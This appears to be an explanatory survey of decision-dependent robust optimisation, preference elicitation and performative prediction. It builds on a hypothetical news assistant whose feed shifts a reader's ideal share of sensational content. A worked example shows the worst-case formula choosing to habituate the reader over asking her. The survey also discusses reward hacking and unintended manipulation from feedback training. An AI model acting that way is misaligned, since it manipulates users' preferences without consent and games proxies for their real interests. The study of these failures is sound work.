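# Decision-dependent uncertainty and AI systems that change the preferences they serve

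## Systems that change the preferences they are built to serve

Decision-dependent uncertainty is uncertainty that a decision itself changes. For example, an airline sets a fare without knowing how many people will want the flight, and the fare changes that number. Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation) and machine learning have models for such situations, where the unknown quantity is usually something like demand, a price or road traffic. AI systems that learn what people want and then act on it raise a similar problem, but the unknown quantity is people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that users' preferences can already shift considerably while they use recommender systems and chatbots, and that the systems' output may be part of the reason.

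In a hypothetical case, a news assistant assembles a daily feed for one reader and controls only the share of sensational items, such as crime, scandal and outrage. The reader has an ideal share. She finds the feed dull if the share is too low and trashy if it is too high, and she likes the feed less the further it is from her ideal. The assistant has to infer this ideal from her clicks and ratings. This would be an ordinary problem of learning a preference and serving it, except that her ideal share rises with exposure. After some months on a feed with more scandal than she would have chosen, she wants more scandal than she used to.

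The gap between the feed and the reader's ideal can therefore close because the assistant adjusts the feed or because her ideal drifts towards what the feed shows. Her ratings look the same either way. If she once wanted little of this material, but now wants a lot and gets a lot, she will sincerely report that she is content, though her earlier self might have been appalled. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

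### Losses, worst cases and fixed points

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the decision that makes some number as small or as large as possible within given limits. For the news assistant, the decision is the share of sensational items, which can range from none to all, and the number is the reader's dissatisfaction. A number to be minimised, such as dissatisfaction or prediction error, is called a loss, and one to be maximised is called a reward. They differ only in sign, but people who fit predictive models mostly speak of loss, while people who train agents to act over many steps mostly speak of reward.

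Often the loss depends on something the decision-maker does not know. One response is to describe the unknown by a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is, and to choose the decision with the lowest loss on average. Robust optimisation does without the probabilities. It keeps an uncertainty set, the set of values that the unknown may take, and judges each decision by its worst case within that set. With x for the decision, u for the unknown and U for the uncertainty set, the problem is

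$$\min_{x}\ \max_{u \in U}\ \text{loss}(x, u)$$

For every decision, find the value in the set that does the most damage; then take the decision for which that damage is smallest.

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, illustrate the method with an investor who spreads money over ten risky assets and wants a high expected return with little chance of a loss. The probabilistic version limits the chance of losing money. The robust version requires that the portfolio lose nothing under any combination of returns in the uncertainty set. Roughly, a bigger set means a smaller chance of a loss and a lower expected return, so the investor can choose how cautious to be by changing the size of the set. They solved 600 robust problems in just under ten minutes, while eight probabilistic ones took more than five hours. When the historical data described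 the future exactly, the probabilistic portfolios did best, though two of the three robust designs came close. When they randomly changed each past return by up to 2 per cent, at least one robust portfolio beat the probabilistic one at every return level they tried. That result comes from a single random trial, though they call it typical.

This example assumes that the investor's purchases do not move the market, so the uncertainty set is the same before and after the decision. An uncertainty set is decision-dependent if its size or position changes with the decision.

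When decisions move the unknown, the movement can stop at a fixed point, which is a value that a rule returns unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that undo themselves, because drivers fill a road after hearing that it is clear. A forecast that was still right after drivers heard it would be a fixed point of the rule that turns forecasts into traffic. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. The argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside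 the square must touch the diagonal somewhere.

For the news assistant, a fixed point is a share of sensational items that the reader would choose for herself after living with it. The corresponding concept in machine learning is a stable point, a model that still fits the data best after people have reacted to it. Neither definition requires the point to be good.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. A Markov decision process describes a task that takes place over a series of steps. It specifies the possible states, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of future steps whose reward counts. The news assistant's state could include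 what the reader currently wants. With a long horizon, the best policy might then give her some bad weeks now to make her easier to please later.

### Unsure of the facts, unsure of the standard

A system that serves people seldom has complete information about what they want. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI should treat human values as uncertain when making decisions, and that treating the objective as fully known leads to systematic error.

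The obvious alternative, optimising a best guess, can fail because the guess may rank options wrongly. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2020), in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, construct a buyer who compares two phones on nine features and slightly prefers one, by 1.980 to 1.970. A standard type of utility formula, with one estimated parameter, scores the other slightly higher, by 1.724 to 1.723. That mistake matters little, but such errors can matter much more when a strong optimiser searches for exactly the places where the guess differs from the truth. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study this failure, usually called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing badly at the goal itself.

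The system therefore uses a value set, which contains every value function (way of ranking outcomes) that the person might hold, as far as the system knows. It then looks for the decision whose worst case across the set is least bad. In operations research this approach is called preference robust optimisation, and it goes back to work by Armbruster and Delage in 2015. An analyst starts from general properties, for instance that more of a good feature never makes a product worse, and that a blend of two acceptable options is acceptable. The analyst then asks the person to compare pairs of options and throws out every value function that contradicts the answers.

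Liu and colleagues build their set differently, from a proxy reward and a trusted reference policy. The set includes every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, which counts heavily against any policy that goes there. In their experiments, this training gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference policy.

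Optimising for the worst case across a set of plausible values can also serve people worse than relying on a single estimate. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a language model against a set of plausible rewards and scored it by a separate reward that stood in for true quality. Plain worst-case training peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard methods that don't use such a set. A variant that minimised worst-case regret, the shortfall against the best policy for whichever reward proves right, reached 1.43.

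A value set can also represent uncertainty that more data would not remove. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) starts from results in ethics that appear to rule out any formal measure of a population's good that satisfies all our strong intuitions. It proposes objectives that stay uncertain by design, such as an ordering that leaves some outcomes unranked. Under this proposal, the set keeps several members however much the system learns.

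A value set has the same mathematical form as any other uncertainty set, but u plays a different role in it. The u in the formula above can stand for tomorrow's demand or for the reader's ideal share without changing the algebra. If a delivery firm is unsure of travel times and its own vans clog the roads, its routes change the quantity it was uncertain about, and a good model has to allow for that. But the firm's loss is hours of delay, and an hour of delay means the same before and after, so if the delays fall, the firm has done better. A survey could measure the reader's ideal share too, but that share is the standard by which she judges the feed. When exposure moves her ideal towards the feed, measured dissatisfaction falls, even though the feed may be worse than ever by the standard she began with.

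In existing work, decisions affect a value set only through what the system learns. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, 2020) studies problems in which the decision-maker must spend resources to learn an unknown value, and tests its method on choosing which questions to ask policy-makers about allocating donor kidneys. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) applies the same idea to priorities among COVID-19 patients. Each answer narrows the set, the narrower set determines the next question, and the final recommendation is the option with the best worst case. This work assumes that answering a question doesn't change the person's preferences. But whenever the news assistant shows a reader an item, her click reveals something about her taste, and seeing the item shifts that taste.

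Three papers treat the person's values as fixed, although their vocabulary can obscure this. Vayanos uses "decision-dependent" to describe when information arrives. Wang and colleagues call their problem decision-dependent because training changes the model's answers and so changes where the learned reward has to extrapolate. Wu and colleagues call uncertainty about preferences "endogenous", which elsewhere means "moved by the decision", but they mean only that the uncertainty concerns the decision-maker's own tastes.

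### The question and four answers to it

Two families of models built for uncertainty about facts might also apply to uncertainty about values when a system's own actions change those values. Decision-dependent robust optimisation accounts for the effect of a decision before it is made, and does not need a fixed point. The retraining form of performative prediction repeatedly fits a model and lets people react to it. It focuses on the stable point, a fixed point at which refitting no longer changes the model.

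Four views compete on whether either family captures the news assistant and its real counterparts:

- Preferences are one more quantity that decisions move, so the modeller adds a rule for how they move and solves the enlarged problem, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, do for a generative model and its users.
- Influence is a matter of planning over many steps, since changing a person often costs something now and pays later, so the right model is a Markov decision process and the horizon is the setting to watch.
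- Changed values change the measure of success, so no model can show that a system did well until someone decides which of the person's preferences, the earlier or the later, should count.
- Whatever the right measure is, designers can limit influence, the difference a system makes to what a person wants, against a baseline such as the course her preferences would have taken without it.

A person can hold more than one of these views, and Carroll and colleagues give arguments for the last three. The views still differ on three points where mathematics or experiment can help.

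One open question is whether a stable point still exists when a system strongly influences preferences. Anyone who treats preferences as just another changing quantity, and relies on retraining to keep up, needs the process to reach such a point. But people who think the measure of success has also changed will not be reassured if it does.

How much AI systems change preferences also matters. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic at hand. A shift of opinion on one topic falls short of a lasting change in values. If the shifts that matter are small, a value set fixed in advance may be good enough, and a limit on influence would guard against very little.

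Finally, the views differ over whether training on user feedback produces manipulation that nobody asked for. Manipulation here means influence that serves the system's objective and that the person did not agree to or could not see. On the planning view, it should appear mainly when the horizon is long enough for the system to benefit from having changed the person. If it also appears in systems trained one step at a time, then shortening the horizon is not enough to prevent it, and the case for an explicit limit on influence is much stronger.

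## Optimisation when decisions change the range of uncertainty

Robust optimisation in its ordinary form fixes the uncertainty set before anyone decides anything. But planners can often act on the set itself. A road agency can strengthen a bridge that might wash out, and a doctor can order another test before choosing a treatment. Operations researchers model this by letting the set vary with the decision, so the worst-case formula becomes

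$$\min_{x}\ \max_{u \in U(x)}\ \text{loss}(x, u)$$

The only change is that U becomes U(x), so the uncertainty set depends on the decision x. Each decision is now evaluated against the worst case in the set it produces, and a decision can be worth taking purely for its effect on that set.

### The linear problem

Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, study the version with linear costs and linear limits, and write ξ for the unknown:

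$$\min_{x,\,y}\ c^{\top}x + f^{\top}y \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i^{\top}x + \xi_i^{\top}y \le b_i \ \ \text{for every } \xi_i \in U_i(x),\quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

Here x and y are lists of decisions, and c and f are lists of their unit costs. The product c⊤x is the sum of each entry of c times the matching entry of x. Each of the m requirements, numbered by i, has a limit b, a list a of known coefficients and a list ξ of unknown ones. The plan must stay within the limit for every ξ in the set. For example, a factory might have to choose production quantities y without knowing how much steel ξ each product will use. The steel in stock is b, and x is spending on better machines, which make steel use more predictable.

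The uncertainty set has the form

$$U(x) = \{\xi : D\xi \le d + \Delta x\}$$

Each row of D defines a linear combination of the unknowns, and the matching entry of d is the upper limit on that combination when x is zero. The matrix Δ gives how far one unit of each decision moves each limit. If Δ is zero, the set is fixed. Suppose a journey takes between 4 and 10 minutes without repairs, and each unit of road repair takes 3 minutes off the upper limit. The rows are then ξ ≤ 10 − 3x and −ξ ≤ −4, so repairs shrink the range. With different entries in Δ, a decision could raise both ends by the same amount, which would move the range without shrinking it.

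The problem becomes much harder when the uncertainty set depends on the decision x. With a fixed set, analysts replace each constraint that must hold for every value in the set with one that must hold in the worst case. Finding the worst case is a maximisation, which they then replace with an equivalent minimisation over dual variables, one for each limit that defines the set. The result is another linear program, which computers solve easily. When the limits depend on x, the dual variables multiply x, and because the solver has to choose both, the problem is no longer linear.

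Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, which is the task of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that all m clauses, such as "p or q or not r", are satisfied.

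The reduction from 3-SAT turns each variable into a decision between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause into an unknown ξ. For the clause "p or q or not r", the uncertainty set requires ξ to be at least p, at least q, at least 1 − r, and at most 1. The planner maximises the worst-case sum of all the ξ. In the worst case, each ξ takes its smallest permitted value, which is the largest of p, q and 1 − r. This value is 1 only if some part of the clause is fully true, so fractional values such as 0.5 are not enough. The planner can therefore achieve a worst-case sum of m, the number of clauses, exactly when some true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause. This means that a fast method for solving the robust problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

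### Yes-or-no decisions and a road network

The problem becomes more manageable when each decision is a yes or a no and all it does is lower the upper bound on one unknown. The set is then

$$U(x) = \{\xi : D\xi \le d,\ \ 0 \le \xi \le v + W(e - x)\}$$

where e is a list of ones, v holds the lower of the two possible upper bounds for each unknown, and W holds the extra room that remains if the planner does nothing. For x = 1 the bound is v, and for x = 0 it is v plus the extra. Nohadani and Sharma avoid the troublesome products by splitting each unknown into a basic part and an extra part. The extra part always stays in the set, but a yes decision attaches a penalty to it large enough that it can no longer make the worst case worse. This moves x out of the limits of the set and into the sum that the worst case maximises, where it causes no trouble.

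The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems are still hard in general, but commercial software solves many large ones. On random networks of 50 to 300 nodes, solution times grew more slowly with this formulation than with the standard one. A trimmed version of the standard formulation was slightly faster still.

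In their small example, a traveller goes from A to B. Each road may turn out up to 50 per cent longer than planned. Its actual length is the planned length times (1 + 0.5ξ), where ξ is between 0 and 1, and the ξ values of all roads add up to at most 1. So one road can be the full 50 per cent longer, or several can be longer by smaller percentages. The planner may also protect a single road, which lowers its largest possible ξ from 1 to 0.2.

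| Method | Route | Planned length | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest planned route | A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| Robust, no protection | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Robust, one road protected | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The shortest planned route depends on one road, from C to B, whose length grows from 64 to 96 in the worst case. The robust route avoids that road and uses five shorter ones, the longest of which is 25.5. If the planner protects the road from C to B, that road can grow only to 70.4. The remaining 0.8 of delay then falls on the road from E to C, which grows from 16 to 22.4, and the total is 108.1 (the paper's text gives 108.5, which doesn't match its own sum).

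The planner has to choose the route and the protection together to get this result, because the best route is attractive only with the protection. By the same arithmetic, keeping the five-road route and protecting its longest road gives 109.15, and keeping A–C–B and protecting the road from C to B gives 113.8.

Nohadani and Sharma suggest that protection could mean rebuilding the road or buying traffic and weather information about it. In the model, both lower the upper bound on the delay. Rebuilding does remove the long delays, but information only narrows the range around the true delay. If that delay is long, the planner learns only that the road is slow, so modelling information as a lower upper bound assumes that the news will be good.

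### Changing the unknown or learning it sooner

This difference also arises in stochastic programming, which uses probabilities where robust optimisation uses sets. Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff (1998) pointed out that the standard approach assumes decisions don't affect the probability distribution. They gave algorithms for a manageable class of the much harder problems where decisions do affect it. In an example that Nohadani and Sharma take from this work, the cost of an item is unknown until somebody produces it, so choosing which items to make also determines which costs the planner learns.

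*A Class of stochastic programs with decision dependent uncertainty* (Goel and Grossmann, 2006) deals only with decisions that affect when information arrives. Goel and Grossmann's earlier work concerned offshore oil and gas fields, whose size nobody knows in advance. A company learns how much a field holds by investing in it, but the investment doesn't change the amount. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) describes a model from 2004 in which spending before a disaster lowers the probability that links in a network will fail, whether or not anyone learns anything from the spending.

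Both kinds are called endogenous uncertainty. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, credit a 2018 paper by Hellemo and colleagues with distinguishing the kind in which decisions affect when uncertainty resolves from the kind in which they affect the probabilities.

Probability theory gives a way to check whether a decision in a model only reveals information or also changes the uncertain quantity. Suppose a geologist puts the chance of a large oil field at 30 per cent. A test well may raise that figure to 80 or lower it to 5, but the average over the possible results, weighted by how likely the geologist thinks each one is, must still be 30. If a decision raises that average to 50, the decision changes the chance that the oil is there. A similar check works when the model uses a set of possible values instead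 of probabilities. Each possible answer to a question leaves a smaller set inside the original one, and together these smaller sets cover the original, because every value that was possible before would have produced some answer. If an action leaves the same smaller set whatever the true value was, it has changed the value rather than revealed it. Passing this check does not prove that the value stayed the same, since an action could move values around within the original set.

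### Sets of probability distributions

Planners often know something about probabilities without knowing them exactly. For example, a shop with a few months of sales records can estimate average demand, but the estimate may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation represents this uncertainty with an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. It then finds the highest average cost each decision could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the decision for which that cost is lowest.

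Luo and Mehrotra let the ambiguity set depend on the decision:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \Big\{ f(x) + \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[h(x, \xi)] \Big\}$$

X is the set of available decisions, f(x) is the part of the cost that involves no uncertainty, and h(x, ξ) is the part that depends on the unknown ξ. E_P is the average when ξ follows the distribution P, and 𝒫(x) is the ambiguity set after decision x.

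Luo and Mehrotra work through five ways to define such a set. One bounds simple averages and the probabilities of individual scenarios, and another bounds the means and how the unknowns vary together. The other three include every distribution close enough to a reference distribution. They measure closeness by how much probability one would have to move and how far (the Wasserstein distance), by the ratios between probabilities (φ-divergence), or by the largest gap between cumulative probabilities (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). The reference, the bounds and the permitted distance can all vary with x. If the unknown can take only finitely many values, each version reduces to a single optimisation problem with finitely many constraints, though usually not a convex one. A solver can then stop at a decision that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Luo and Mehrotra refer readers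 to slower global methods.

Rahimian and Mehrotra test whether modelling the dependence is worth the extra work by comparing models that include it with models that leave it out. In their main test, a seller chooses prices and stock levels for several products before demand is known. Raising the price of one product lowers average demand for it and raises average demand for close substitutes. In the model with dependence, the ambiguity set changes with the prices, while in the other model it is fixed based on past sales. They run a similar comparison for a company deciding where to open facilities, where people who live near a facility are more likely to use it.

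Including the dependence lowered costs on fresh data by up to 11 per cent on average in the pricing problem and up to 7 per cent in the location problem. It also reduced post-decision disappointment, the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the predicted cost, by up to 65 per cent. Part of this improvement came from less optimistic predictions, as the predicted costs tended to be higher. Medium and large pricing problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve when the dependence was included. With three products and 5,000 demand scenarios, they took more than twenty minutes on average, while every problem with a fixed ambiguity set took less than a minute on average.

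Ignoring the dependence did the most harm when prices had a strong effect on average demand. When prices mainly affected how widely demand varied, the two models differed much less. Rahimian and Mehrotra explain that a shift in average demand directly affects revenue and shortages, whereas a change in spread mostly affects protection against rare extremes.

These tests probably make the dependent model look better than it would in practice, because the fresh demand data came from the same price formula that the model used. A real seller would have to estimate that formula and would get some of it wrong. Still, the result is relevant to the news assistant. If exposure raises the reader's ideal share of sensational items, her average taste shifts, and an assistant that ignores this makes the more serious kind of mistake. But unlike the reader, whose preferences may change, the seller in the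 pricing test values money the same way before and after the price change.

### Questions that shrink a value set

Preference robust optimisation applies the same worst-case method to a value set. In the 2015 paper *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider every utility function that fits what the analyst knows, for instance that the person avoids risk or prefers one lottery to another. A utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. They showed that several versions of this problem remain tractable.

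The value set also depends on which comparisons the system presents. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) represents a person's values as a list u of weights, one for each attribute of the options. An option's value is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by the matching weight. Each comparison the person makes then limits what the weights can be.

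Suppose a housing agency judges policies by efficiency and fairness, with weights w and 1 − w. Policy A scores 8 on efficiency and 4 on fairness, and policy B scores 5 and 9. Then A is worth 4 + 4w and B is worth 9 − 4w. If the agency prefers B, the range of possible values for w shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0.625]. People give inconsistent answers when two options are close, so Vayanos and colleagues allow some slack in each comparison, up to a total of Γ over all questions. With a slack of 0.4 on this answer, the range would be [0, 0.675].

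Choosing questions that lead to a good final recommendation involves four nested steps. The system picks its questions, the answers turn out as unhelpful as they can be, the system recommends an option, and the option is judged under the least favourable weights that the answers leave possible. This problem is also NP-hard when the system has to choose from a list of separate options. Vayanos and colleagues found that switching the goal from worst-case utility to worst-case regret changed which questions were worth asking. They applied the method to policies for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 units had become available in a year.

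In this model, an answer can be bad as well as good, so information cannot be valued on the assumption that the answer will be good. The person's true weights stay fixed throughout, although she may not be able to state them. Vayanos and colleagues distinguish this from problems of monitoring a system that changes during observation, because "the state of the system does not change in our case".

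A system can ask only a limited number of questions. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) tests several schemes for choosing them. One picks the question whose dividing line passes closest to the centre of the remaining set, so that either answer removes a large part of it, and asks ten questions in one test. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, this approach and two others are not guaranteed to narrow the set to a single function, however many questions the system asks. It also notes that the cost of each question is often high in automated investment advice. An optimiser with another way to shrink the set would therefore have a reason to use it.

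### Asking the reader or habituating her

Return to the news assistant, with invented numbers. The assistant knows only that the reader's ideal share of sensational items lies somewhere between 0 and 0.8. Her dissatisfaction is the distance between her ideal θ and the share x in her feed. The assistant chooses a preliminary action a, which may cost something, and then sets the feed to minimise the worst-case distance:

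$$\min_{a}\ \Big\{\text{cost}(a) + \min_{x}\ \max_{\theta \in U(a)} |x - \theta|\Big\}$$

If the assistant guesses, its best choice is the midpoint, 0.4, which could be off by as much as 0.4 in either direction. It could instead ask her some questions, which adds a penalty of 0.05 for time and irritation but narrows the range to an interval of width 0.2. Wherever that interval falls in the original range, its midpoint is off by at most 0.1, so the total is at most 0.15. Or the assistant could fill her feed with scandal for a few weeks. This adds a penalty of 0.03 for temporary dissatisfaction, and afterwards her ideal lies between 0.7 and 0.9 wherever it began. A feed of 0.8 is then off by at most 0.1, so the total is at most 0.13.

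| Action | Cost | Interval afterwards | Largest error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | [0, 0.8] | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Ask | 0.05 | some interval of width 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Habituate | 0.03 | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.1 | 0.13 |

The best solution is therefore to habituate her. The formula uses only the cost of each action and the width of the interval it leaves, and habituation leaves an interval of the same width for less money. This result does not require a mistake in the calculation or an intention to manipulate anyone.

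In this example, the optimiser would ask if the penalty for asking were below 0.03, or if asking left an interval narrower than 0.16 at the present penalty. But these changes would only move the threshold at which it chooses habituation. Questions can narrow the interval only as far as the reader's own consistency allows. Habituation has no such limit, so if a longer campaign could fix her ideal within 0.01, the formula would score it higher for that precision.

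Requiring every new interval to lie inside the old one would rule out only some forms of habituation. It would exclude [0.7, 0.9], since the reader's ideal was never above 0.8, but not a campaign that moved her ideal into [0.6, 0.8] for the same 0.03, which also totals 0.13. To detect such a campaign, a designer has to compare all the intervals that each action could leave. Questioning can leave an interval anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on the reader's answers, whereas the campaign leaves [0.6, 0.8] whatever she wanted at the start. The objective doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the width of the worst interval.

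The ranking would be very different under her original ideal. She might have wanted no sensational items at all, and a feed of 0.8 would then miss by 0.8. Adding the penalty for habituation brings the total to 0.83, more than twice the total for a blind guess. The formula does not determine whether her old ideal or her new one should count.

### What the method assumes

The example works only if the effect of each action on the set is known in advance. Nohadani and Sharma say that the influence matrix Δ can come from data or from the context of an application, but their method takes it as given. Luo and Mehrotra describe a 2015 pricing model by Hu and colleagues that relaxes this kind of assumption. The model uses past sales to build a family of decreasing, convex curves that could relate price to demand, rather than assuming the relation is known, and chooses a price that does well against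 the worst of them. An assistant could in principle treat the effect of exposure on taste in the same way, if its designers had some idea of the shape of that effect.

The loss also has to mean the same thing throughout, as hours of delay do. In the news example, the loss is always calculated as |x − θ|, but habituation changes θ, so a value of x that is 0.1 from her new ideal may be far from her old one. It is still mathematically possible to compare losses measured from the two ideals, even if they don't mean the same thing.

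Finally, the solution takes its own effects into account. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by rewriting such problems as a game between a leader, who chooses the decision, and a follower, who responds with the worst case that the decision allows. The leader works out the response before moving. In the same way, the assistant computes that habituation leads to [0.7, 0.9] and picks a feed of 0.8 to match. This takes one calculation, and the answer doesn't have to be a fixed point of any process of adjustment.

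A decision-maker who doesn't know the effects of their decisions in advance may have to act, observe what happens and estimate again. In a 2012 model by Lee and colleagues, which Luo and Mehrotra mention, a seller re-estimates demand before each new decision, although earlier decisions have affected the demand being measured. Lee and colleagues give conditions under which this cycle of estimating and deciding converges. A search for stable points requires this sort of guarantee.

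## Prediction when the forecast changes what it forecasts

A seller who re-estimates demand after every price change faces a problem that economists first met in forecasting. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and so change the outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) addressed this problem by separating private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asking when a public forecast can still come true.

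### A forecast that comes true after publication

A forecast ŷ comes true if it equals R(ŷ), the outcome that follows its publication. If R has no jumps, such a forecast exists for any outcome between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, by the argument with the square and its diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several outcomes at once.

In the elections that Simon studied, a forecast can help the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her result by half a point. A forecast of 60 then produces a result of 55, but a forecast of 56.7 lowers her result by 3.3 points, to 56.7.

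The argument fails if voters react abruptly. Suppose some of her supporters stay at home as soon as a forecast exceeds 55, so that she gets 50 instead of 60. Every forecast up to 55 then produces 60 and every higher one produces 50, so none is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when outcomes are random, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct forecast exists conceptually. Even where the 1954 result holds, it gives no method for finding a correct forecast, and there may be several.

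### Models that shift their own data

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They replaced the single published number with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which customers will default. Customers with a high predicted risk pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Other customers change their payment habits once they know the bank scores them, so the patterns in its old records no longer hold.

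Write θ for the model's parameters, z for one person's data and ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on that person. The average loss of θ on a distribution D is its risk:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. Performative prediction replaces it with a distribution map, a rule that gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that people produce once a company deploys θ. The map's sensitivity is a number ε such that, for any two models,

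$$W(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which Luo and Mehrotra also use to define ambiguity sets. If ε is 0, people do not react to the model.

Two kinds of model could count as a solution. A stable point is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS}))$$

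The performative optimum has the lowest risk once its own effect on the data is counted:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

The first formula compares alternative values of θ on fixed data, while the second evaluates each θ on the data it would produce. This second quantity, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the performative risk. The performative optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable point, but a company can check stability far more easily. To check stability, it collects data under the current model, refits, and sees whether another model does better on those data. To check optimality, it would need to know how people would respond to every other model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data collected there never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

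Sometimes the two solutions coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes an app that predicts the length of a trip from the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip takes 30 minutes in sunshine and 42 in rain before any effect of the forecast, and that each minute the app forecasts above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 42 produces a trip of 36 minutes, and a forecast of 38 produces one of 38. The model that forecasts 38 for rain and 30 for sunshine is stable. It is also optimal, because it makes no errors and loss cannot be below zero.

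### Why retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining, which means fitting the next model to the data that the last one brought about:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_k))$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss has two properties and people don't react too strongly to the model. The first property, strong convexity, means that the slope of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit the model moves away from the best fit. The second, smoothness, means that the slope at any given model changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.

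If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model:

$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS} \rVert$$

The proof compares two starting models, θ and φ. Retraining from θ produces G(θ), the model that best fits D(θ).

1. G(φ) is the best fit to D(φ), so on those data the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, an inequality replaces the zero and the argument still works.)
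2. Now replace D(φ) with D(θ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and the slope changes by at most β per unit of movement. The slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. On D(θ) the best fit is G(θ). The slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there, so at G(φ) it is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
4. The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives

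$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\phi) \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \phi \rVert$$

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. Each retraining step is also at most εβ/γ times as long as the one before, so the models converge to the stable point. Banach's fixed-point theorem is the general form of this last argument.

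The inequality compares how strongly refitting pulls the model towards the bottom of the bowl with how far people's reaction moves the bowl. For retraining by small steps down the slope, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that γ/β is a sharp threshold, at or above which the method can fail whatever the step sizes.

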